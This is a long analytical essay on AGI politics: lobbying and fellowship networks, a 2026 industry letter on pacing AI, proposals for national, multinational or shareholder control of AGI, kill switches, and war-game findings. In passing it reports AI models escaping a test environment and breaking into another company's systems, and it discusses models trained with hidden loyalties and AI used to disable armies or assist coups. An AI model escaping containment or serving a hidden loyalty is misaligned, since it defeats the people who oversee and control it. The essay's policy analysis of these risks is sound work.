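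The computer scientist Hugo de Garis predicted a political conflict over AGI long before there was a product to regulate. *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, a mailing-list post from August 1997, discusses the two sides he predicted. Christianity Today's *Human Nature on Trial* (2006) introduced his book on the subject to evangelical readers.

*The Artilect War*, a 2008 conference paper by de Garis, gives the fullest short account of the dispute over whether to build "artilects", artificial intellects trillions of trillions of times more capable than a person. Cosmists want to build them, partly from something like religious feeling. Terrans want to stop them for fear that artilects would treat people as pests. A third group, the Cyborgs, want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. De Garis expected this dispute to dominate the century's politics, as the question of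 who should own capital had dominated the previous two. He expected political parties to form around it as household robots became cleverer, then saboteurs to attack factories, and finally the Terrans to strike first in a war that would kill billions.

His predicted death toll is almost useless as evidence, because he extrapolated it from three earlier wars. His remarks on institutions look more accurate now. He expected the AI industry's economic weight to make it hard to stop. He also expected rivalry between the United States and China to make Cosmism "an entrenched philosophy" in both defence departments, because neither could let the other get ahead. The Pentagon's insistence on unrestricted lawful use of Claude is at least consistent with this.

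De Garis was less accurate about political parties. In the United States, both sides of the argument have supporters among Republicans and Democrats, and many people involved care more about chatbots or wages than about human survival. De Garis also asked his audiences to vote on whether to build artilects, or godlike machines, despite the risk. The votes usually split somewhere between 60/40 and 40/60. People who attend such talks are an unusual sample, but he noticed that most of them were torn, as he was himself while building an artificial brain in China. Leaders of frontier developers are now often torn in the same way, and warn about systems that they continue to build.

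### Fellowships, access and draft bills

An ideological movement may be able to help choose the people who advise legislators. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was helping to pay for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. The foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, has long treated catastrophic risk from AI as a priority. Critics worried that the fellows would shift attention from present dangers to distant ones.

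Conservatives have also built a network. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes a fellowship for mid-career staff in Congress and the administration, run by the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. The think tank also co-sponsors a programme of dinners, expert sessions and trips to San Francisco for more senior people. Its chief economist, Samuel Hammond, says congressional staff increasingly come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given no other direction. An adviser consulted at that stage can help decide what the boss should do.

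Placing a fellow is evidence only of access, because the fellow may share none of the donor's views and the senator may ignore her. Some fellows also come from outside the movements. Wagstaff (2026), in *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*, describes advising Senator Mark Kelly after 19 years at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where she worked on machine learning for space exploration. To measure the donors' influence, researchers would need to know which offices applied for a fellow and did not get one, then compare the bills those offices later sponsored with the bills sponsored by offices that got one.

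Famous people can get access without a fellowship. When Andreessen published his manifesto, he already had the attention of Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, according to Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023). He was due to appear as a star guest at Schumer's private AI forum eight days later.

Draft bills are better evidence, because researchers can compare what the advocates wanted with what became law. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored California's SB 1047, which means it helped write the bill and campaigned for it. Campaigners were also behind SB 53, the narrower law that followed the veto of SB 1047. They thus got a law on catastrophic risk, but without most of the duties they had first asked for. They had more control over the law's subject than over how much it would cost the companies.

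### An experiment on state legislators

Most evidence on movements has the same flaw as the evidence on lobbying, because advocates may approach legislators who already agree with them. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning the message each office received. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices.

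Each email contained a story, expert information or, for the control group, background on the think tank, and its theme was either technological competition or the ethics of AI. The Living Library describes one story about growing competition between the United States and China and another about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a facial-recognition error. The researchers then recorded who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended a webinar.

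Engagement was 28 per cent higher than in the control group among offices that received expert information, and 34 per cent higher among those that received a story. These are relative increases, so if 100 of every 1,000 control offices had responded, 128 and 134 of every 1,000 would have responded in the other two groups. Schiff and Schiff conclude that stories worked as well as expertise, even on a technical subject. The ethical theme worked as well as the competitive one. Offices were more responsive in states with more professional legislatures and in those with less experience of AI policy.

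These results are encouraging for movements with few engineers, because a true story about one wrongful arrest is easier to produce than a technical assessment. They also suggest that companies gain no automatic advantage from talking about China, a common industry tactic according to the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed. The greater response in inexperienced states may mean that the first group to bring legislators a good story has an opportunity that later groups won't get.

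But a click is a small commitment, and often a staff member makes it. The experiment did not measure whether any legislator changed a bill or a vote. It also covered only some of the movements, since the researchers did not test messages about human extinction or lost jobs. The study appeared in July 2023, well before state legislators faced more than a thousand AI bills in a single year, so an email that was novel then may now be one of many.

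The political scientist Adam Zelizer ran an experiment closer to actual decisions. He told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that he briefed about 75 members of a Southern state legislature on bills they were considering. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and randomly chose four for each legislator, so he could see whether a briefing changed that legislator's position. A similar test with AI bills, using briefings from rival movements, would reveal far more about who can influence the rules.

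### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The week before, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. The signatories warned that AI could soon automate AI research and accelerate beyond people's ability to control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

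The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026) that those he had talked to wanted only the option of a pause. The signatories were also vague about the tools a pause would require. A workable scheme would need at least a way to check that rivals, including Chinese ones, had really slowed down.

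A copy of the launch-day list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 were anonymous. A day later there were 1,224. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Mowshowitz quotes a rough estimate of how far support extended:

| Company | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
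| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The other employees did not necessarily refuse to sign. The LinkedIn totals include people outside research, and the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior staff. Still, Anthropic supplied about half of the signatures from these three companies, so the letter represents the industry less evenly than its famous names suggest.

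Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the 2026 employees' letter, a sharp change from 2024. That year, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published a letter asking for the right to criticise their employers, presenting themselves as a check on companies that the government did not oversee. The Hill reported that six of them stayed anonymous. The 2026 employees had prestige, like the atomic scientists who lobbied Congress in 1945, but many also had their employers' support. That support made their letter harder for politicians to dismiss and less useful as independent testimony.

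Lawmakers then adopted the letter's language. On 3 September the main sponsors of the New York, Illinois and California frontier laws published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They wrote that coordinated efforts "to pace the frontier" were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They went further than the employees by asking the companies to agree immediately on a pacing framework that outsiders could verify. Amodei published his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" nine days later.

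This is good evidence of agenda-setting, but it doesn't show that the letter changed a law or that campaigners wrote the legislators' statement. The statement is also an odd use of power. Five legislators with some formal control over AI rules asked the companies to write the next one themselves, because they expected the technology to move faster than government.

### Do risk-focused groups serve the companies they criticise?

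Two opposing camps accuse the risk-focused groups of helping the industry. Critics of corporate power say that talk of all-powerful machines exaggerates what the products can do and distracts officials from the harm those products already cause. Accelerationists say that fear leads to licences only rich developers can afford. Andreessen made this argument in another 2023 essay, which drew on Yandle's idea of bootleggers and Baptists.

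Some of the links are real. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded FLI, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Anthropic later helped fund Public First. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the language of "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The idea also had a corporate source. Nolan notes that Anthropic argued in June that the world lacked the tools to pace AI deliberately, which is close to what its employees signed in July.

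The groups can best reply by pointing to their demands. A ban on superintelligence would forbid the product that the frontier developers' investors are paying for, and prison for executives would not benefit anyone's donors. Several of these groups also criticize the companies' softer proposals. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants development halted, said the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" were still playing down the danger. He compared them to engineers who know that a bridge may collapse but open their statement by praising the better commutes it could bring.

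In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether fear of catastrophe crowds out other concerns, using survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about existential risk made readers more worried about it but no less worried about present harms. This may not hold for officials, because committees have limited time and hearings on extinction could displace hearings on present harms such as wrongful arrests.

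The accusation is therefore most plausible for disclosure rules that copy what leading companies already do and for letters that the companies helped to write, and it is implausible for a ban. A group's behaviour when its demands would hurt a friendly company's business is more informative than its list of donors. If Anthropic sought an exception from a pacing rule, for example, the groups it has funded would have to choose between the rule and their donor.

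### Where the camps agree, and what divides them

Movements with different goals often support the same rule, at least while its details are vague.

| Rule | Why different camps support it | What could divide them |
|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence until it is safe | Risk groups fear extinction, unions fear for jobs, and religious groups object to replacing people | Proof of safety, which would answer only the first objection |
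| Liability for developers | Parents want redress, and risk groups want companies to be more careful | Whether small developers and makers of free models should pay too |
| Freedom to publish model weights | Accelerationists want fast progress, and some critics of corporate power want alternatives to the giants | Risk groups' objection that nobody can recall a dangerous model |
| Limits on data centres | Residents dislike the costs, and some risk groups want less training | A company's offer to build elsewhere |

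The Pro-Human declaration shows how a broad coalition deals with these differences. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) counts 34 principles, but none of them bars employers from replacing workers with AI, mentions racial discrimination or gives towns a veto over data centres. The unions, civil rights advocates and local campaigners who signed may have left out their most specific demands so that others could sign too. Even so, one signatory, the Project Liberty Institute, added that the provisions on liability and competition "will need elaboration". Legislators would have to work out those details, and each choice would disappoint part of the coalition.

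Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, signed it alongside people whose main fear is superintelligence. In 2023 Fortune had described her as seeing no positive use for generative AI because of its ties to the largest technology companies. She can support a ban without sharing the other signatories' reasons. They might disagree about a government laboratory that developed superintelligence safely and in secret, which some risk groups could accept but a critic of concentrated power probably would not.

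Opposing camps can also use the same words. Andreessen and the declaration's signatories both condemn monopolies and regulatory capture, but he wants fewer rules for companies to capture, while they want independent regulators with the power to overrule the companies. A politician who promises both camps to fight capture can therefore leave each expecting different policies.

The most visible split of 2026 was over open models. In July, technology companies published a letter praising models whose weights anyone can download. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that Anthropic had not signed. Three days later the company said it had never advocated a ban on such models, but Amodei warned that criminals could misuse them and authoritarian states could overtake the United States. "Pacing the Frontier" appeared that same month, "days after the same labs championed openness", according to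 The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. Openness and pacing are hard to combine, because a pacing agreement among a few companies would do little to restrain people who can further train a model that is already public.

Party loyalty can break alliances that survive disputes over substance. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, studied early AI policymaking in state legislatures, which looked bipartisan at first and then became polarised. More generally, CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) found that state legislators follow both their constituents and national politicians, and respond more strongly to politically engaged partisans in their own states. A coalition of evangelicals, unions and scientists may therefore lose a Republican legislature's support as soon as a Republican president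 opposes it, much as Doug Fiefia's bill did in Utah.

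## War games, expert panels and scenarios: who takes control as AGI nears

Private companies own the leading AI models, and governments set some of the conditions for selling them. This may change if AGI could design weapons or multiply a country's economic output, because a government might then decide that it was too important to leave to shareholders. Nobody has seen this happen, so the evidence is mostly arguments, role-playing exercises and expert opinion, plus a few recent events.

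### The case that governments will take over

A state can monitor a company on its territory, and it has police and soldiers, which the company lacks. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, argues that a government would therefore step in, or threaten to, once a company was clearly becoming extremely powerful. Forethought expects that a private AGI project would end up under government leadership anyway, but that officials would have set up the arrangement hastily and without other countries.

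*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) points out that governments were closely involved in nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications, which makes today's private development of AI unusual. It also cites a finding by RAND, an American research organisation, that without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined foreign state from stealing their models. A developer might therefore ask for government protection, which would probably come with conditions such as staff vetting.

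There is also a political motive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, contrasts AGI companies with defence contractors, which protect themselves partly by placing factories in politically important districts. AGI companies would employ few people relative to their value, and voters might blame them for job losses. If they also made enormous profits, they would be a tempting target.

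A government can control a company without owning it. The US government has no stake in most defence contractors, as Bostrom notes, but it is their main customer, clears their staff, restricts their exports and stations its own employees in their factories. It has less of this kind of power over frontier developers, which earn most of their money from other customers.

In June 2026 an export order took Claude Fable 5 off the market, which is better evidence than any of these arguments that officials will act when a model worries them. They did not need a new law or a change of ownership to do it. But they restricted the model for less than three weeks and left Anthropic's managers in charge.

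### Why governments might act too late, or fail

Officials may not recognise AGI when it arrives. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported on a meeting at which two members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, and outside experts discussed steps worth taking now. The participants broadly agreed that advanced AI could pose serious risks, but considered the concept of AGI contested and its timing uncertain. They expected the risks to grow as systems gained abilities, rather than at a single milestone. If they are right, there may be no clear moment for a takeover.

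A government that seized a developer's computers would still need the developer's staff. Forethought accepts in a second note, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), that some of the best American researchers might be reluctant to work on a government project. This gives them some bargaining power, and the letter that more than a thousand AI workers signed in July shows that they can organise. Their power would shrink if AI learned to do their jobs, because the government would then need fewer of them.

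American law would make a government takeover slower and more expensive, which matters most if events move quickly. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised it. The Constitution also requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property, and the compensation for a leading developer would be very large. But Congress could authorise a seizure and pay for it, and judges may defer to the president on security, as one of the two courts in the Anthropic cases did.

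A government might also take formal control and then lose effective control to whoever had shaped the AGI its officials relied on. Forethought's argument from force has a related weakness, because the state's army guarantees its control only as long as the company cannot use its system to disable that army. Forethought itself thinks a fast enough leap in AI capabilities could allow the company to do this.

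### A national project

If the United States nationalised AGI development, or directed it as it did the Manhattan Project, the president would have formal control, subject to whatever oversight Congress insisted on. The project would mainly serve the state's goals, which include staying ahead of China, preventing theft and supplying the armed forces. It could end the race among American companies, giving their engineers more time for safety work. But a rival state would have even more reason to build its own AGI, so the project might only replace a race between companies with one between countries.

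Whether a national project would be democratic depends on how much the voters' representatives know about it. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and that Vice President Harry Truman did not learn of it until President Roosevelt died. Even a well-supervised American project would give no vote to the 95.8 per cent of humanity who live outside the United States.

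### A consortium of countries

Forethought tentatively prefers an international project modelled on Intelsat, the treaty organisation that built a global satellite network and gave its members votes in proportion to their investment. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban training frontier models outside the project and hire one or more companies to build AGI.

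The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, so it could settle most questions alone and nobody could outvote it. Major decisions, such as what behaviour to train into the system and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. Four founders could therefore block a release that the United States wanted.

The voting rule has a possible loophole. Companies could buy some of the 23 per cent of shares set aside for later investors, but could not vote. If companies bought all of those shares and the project left them out of the count, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 per cent, or about 68 per cent of the vote. It would then have a two-thirds majority by itself, and would need only the consent of six founders.

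Votes would mean little if the United States could seize the project, so Forethought wants half of the data centres outside the country, encrypted models that only six founders together can unlock, and "kill switches" available to the founders' leaders. If any one government could use a switch, it could threaten to shut the project down unless its demands were met. To avoid this, Bostrom describes data centres that keep running as long as they receive signed messages from a minimum number of countries. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, at least six countries would have to withhold their messages to shut the project down.

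The consortium would serve the founders' shared interests first. Other countries that stopped training frontier models would get cheap access, trade and some shares, but little control. Forethought admits this is unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the most the United States would accept. The United States may not accept even this. Forethought suggests that allies could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines if Washington refused, but concedes that such threats are far from likely today.

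*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a stricter version, in which a consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI and its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. This would give safety officials more time, but it would work only if every country capable of building AGI joined or complied with the moratorium.

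### A regulated company with shareholders around the world

Bostrom would rather keep AGI in one or more companies whose shares anyone can buy, including citizens and governments of rival countries. He calls this "open global investment". The host government would set safety rules and could block dangerous products, but it would promise not to nationalise the company, impose special taxes or force foreigners to sell. Foreign investors would then have less reason to race against the company or sabotage it. Politicians and wealthy people who owned shares would have a personal reason to oppose a seizure.

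He argues that this would be fairer to the world than an American national project, and supports the claim with the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to almost 1 (one person has everything). The coefficient would be about 0.96 if all Americans had equal stakes in a national project and nobody else had any. He estimates that it is between 0.90 and 0.92 for global share ownership.

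That difference is smaller than it may sound. If a fraction p of the population shares everything equally and the rest have nothing, the coefficient is 1 − p. A coefficient of 0.91 therefore describes the same inequality as a world where 9 per cent of people own everything, compared with 4.2 per cent in the national project. Taxes on the company's profits would spread the benefits further, as Bostrom says, but would leave the distribution of votes unchanged.

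Votes could be much more concentrated than profits. In Bostrom's illustration, ordinary shares carry one vote each, and shares in a special class, which could go to founders, carry 1,000. If the founders' special shares made up 1 per cent of all shares and everyone else held ordinary ones, the founders would have 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom says the numbers are only examples and that voting rights should ideally be widely distributed too, but founders would have to agree to this.

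The most serious weakness is that officials who own shares have a reason to protect the company from costly safety rules as well as from confiscation, which is the protection Bostrom wants. A legislator's pension fund, for example, might lose money if the government delayed a dangerous model. This would be a form of regulatory capture that required no lobbying. Governments could reduce the problem by barring the people who write and enforce AI rules from holding the shares, though that would also remove some of the protection against confiscation.

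His proposal is the closest of the three to existing practice. When he wrote in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies, but Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. The Fable 5 order shows that owning such shares might do little to protect foreigners, because a government could let them own part of a developer and still forbid them to use its best model.

| | National project | Consortium of countries | Company with worldwide shareholders |
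|---|---|---|---|
| Who has formal control | The president, with some oversight by Congress | The founding governments, led by the United States | The board and shareholders, under the host government's rules |
| Whose goals come first | The state's | The founders' | Investors' and the host government's |
| Who has little say | Everyone abroad, and perhaps most citizens | Countries outside the consortium | People without shares |
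| What could restrain abuse | Elections, courts and Congress | Allies' votes and kill switches | Conflict between the company and the state |
| What could defeat it | Secrecy | An American refusal to join, or a later seizure | Shareholders' influence over the rules |

### When control of the regulator is itself the danger

Anyone who has seized a country has needed help from many people, such as soldiers, police, officials and technicians. Many coups and repressive orders have failed because those people refused to cooperate. If AI systems could do their work, a small group might no longer need their cooperation. Bostrom lists intelligence analysis, propaganda, policing and military operations as tasks that AGI could automate, and warns that automating them could assist a coup.

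The small group might be a company's leaders. Forethought expects a private AGI to follow either the chief executive or the company's governing bodies, and thinks the executive could outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it. The group might also be a president and a few advisers in charge of a national project. Putting AGI under government control removes the risk from company leaders but can increase the risk from a president and advisers.

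A regulator could help either group. If only one project could get a licence, the regulator would remove the competitors that might resist or expose that project. If test results were secret, outsiders could not learn that a model had been trained to obey one person. The emergency power in the proposed FRONTIER Act could stop a catastrophe, but a president who wanted to stay in office unlawfully might use it against every developer except a friendly one. The right to a court hearing and the copy of each order for Congress therefore protect the public as well as companies.

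Inspectors would also need to check for hidden loyalties, including loyalty to the government that employs them. Neither a developer nor a defence ministry is well placed to do this alone, because either might benefit from such a loyalty.

Forethought uses this danger to argue that several democratic governments should share control, rather than one holding it alone. Replacing a single ruler with a system that represents 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion multiplies it only by about ten. On this view, most of the gain comes from avoiding autocracy. The argument treats each tenfold increase as equally valuable, which people left out of the consortium have little reason to accept. It is stronger as a case for preventing autocracy, since allied governments that share control would have a motive and some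 means to resist a member that turned authoritarian.

### What players did in crisis exercises

RAND's "Day After" exercises test how officials might respond to AGI. Participants play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior group that advises the US president on security. They receive news of an AI crisis, discuss options their staff have prepared and recommend a response. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 hours of play. Each run lasts two hours, which implies an average of about 13 players. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has since reported running hundreds of simulations in total.

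The scenarios differ in what threatens the country. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs about a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents that nobody controls. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs about a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-designed virus. Their 119 participants included senior government officials, analysts and subject-matter experts.

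The result most relevant to control comes from a third scenario, about a foreign AGI programme. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found that players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted more aggressive action, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures.

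This suggests that "government control" could mean control by very few people. Other departments, lawyers and Congress get a say through the usual procedures. Officials who believed they had only weeks to act might skip those procedures, even if they did not want to seize power for themselves.

The exercises cannot show whether a government would win a conflict with a developer, because every player is an American official. Nobody plays a chief executive who refuses an order or a judge who suspends it. Players also risk nothing by recommending drastic action in a two-hour game. Girven describes the goal as preparedness rather than prediction. Predd and colleagues' finding might partly reflect temperament, since people who already favour aggressive policies may be quicker to see AGI as a decisive weapon. RAND could check this by randomly briefing some groups that the first country's lead would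 last and others that rivals would soon catch up.

Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about the AI race, is better suited to studying conflicts over control because companies and states can resist each other. Its players represent the American and Chinese governments and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Facilitators reviewing 43 games over four years reported that races tended to be destabilising, that players needed to cooperate to avoid catastrophe, and that the interests of companies and states were hard to reconcile. But the game's designers decide how dangerous racing is, so the finding that races are destabilising is partly built into the rules. The players' behaviour is more informative, especially when they break agreements that the rules would have rewarded them for keeping.

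### What expert panels were asked, and what they weren't

The Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, has run two studies of who should govern AGI. One of them, *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023), collects the views of 55 experts and prominent figures on 22 questions. Some gave interviews or wrote answers, and the researchers took the others' views from statements already online. Participants chose which questions to answer, so the study is a source of ideas rather than a measure of expert opinion.

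The second study was a Delphi survey, in which participants can read each other's answers and revise their own. The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) reports that 338 people from 65 countries signed in at the end of 2023 and 229 answered at least one question. Between 179 and 190 people rated how effective each of five global arrangements would be.

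| Arrangement | High or very high | Low or very low |
|---|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies and others, helped by narrow AI systems that monitor AGI | 51% | 19% |
| A UN agency for AGI that shares some tasks with other UN bodies | 47% | 25% |
| AGI that emerges from many developers and has no owner | 45% | 25% |
| The most powerful chips kept in a few centres under international supervision | 42% | 36% |
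| A UN agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 41% | 26% |

No arrangement clearly won. The panel was not a random sample, and the ten points between first and last place could easily be due to who took part. Participants disagreed most about supervised chip centres, probably because this plan would take the most away from companies and governments. Almost as many people favoured AGI without an owner, which would leave nobody in formal control, as favoured a new UN agency.

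The panel did not rate a national project or a regulated company, so its answers cannot show whether experts prefer global control to either. It also considered effectiveness but not whether powerful states would agree. Seventy per cent of respondents gave one of the two highest scores to a way to switch off an AGI that broke its operating rules, but the licensing questions covered only "nonmilitary" AGI, so the scheme would have excluded systems built for an army.

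Forecasters have studied when AGI will arrive much more than who will control it. Forethought expects governments to intervene but gives neither a date nor a probability, so no one can score the prediction. Writers often use "government control" to cover a federal licence for training runs, a government seat on a developer's board and full nationalisation. A useful forecast would separate these, because they would put different people in charge and the first could happen without the others. Even a good expert panel would have few past cases to learn from, so its probabilities would mainly reflect what informed people believe now.

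### The US–China dialogue

International control of AGI depends first on the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the US government announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Neither step limits what the two countries may build. Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November.

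The governments described the talks differently. The US said both sides had agreed on the term "super intelligence", while China's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to press reports. "Super intelligence" suggests a discussion of systems that could escape control, while "AI" could more easily include trade and chips. But four days later Trump told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the disagreement may matter less than it seems.

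A RAND newsletter describes the two countries' choice as a possible prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. Whether it is one depends on how dangerous they think AGI is. Suppose that a country gains W if it races alone and loses L if it is left behind, and that each country that races adds a probability r of a catastrophe in which both lose C.

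- If the rival slows down, racing is worth W − rC and slowing down is worth 0. A country races if rC is less than W.
- If the rival races, racing is worth −2rC and slowing down is worth −L − rC. A country races if rC is less than L.

This example uses invented values of 10 for W, 20 for L and 1,000 for C. If r is 0.5 per cent, rC is 5 and both countries race. Each then loses 10, though neither would lose anything if both slowed down. If r is 1.5 per cent, rC is 15 and each country prefers to do what the other does. If r is 3 per cent, rC is 30 and each slows down whatever the other does.

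A dialogue could raise both governments' estimates of r by giving them evidence about accidents, some of which might come through the incident channel. In the middle case, each government would also need confidence that the other had slowed down. Talks alone cannot provide that confidence, and inspections would raise the problem of who gives up an advantage first, which defeated the Baruch Plan. At the lowest level of danger, each side would still gain by racing even with perfect information, so they would need penalties that made cheating unprofitable.

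Any agreement would also have to cover companies that did not negotiate it. The US government would need a law, a licence or an export order to bind American developers, and the Chinese government would have to bind Chinese ones. Other countries would face limits that these two governments had chosen, perhaps mainly to protect their own lead. The first strong evidence of shared control would be a commitment that either government could check and that required both to give something up, such as a cap on training runs, monitored by inspectors in the largest data centres.
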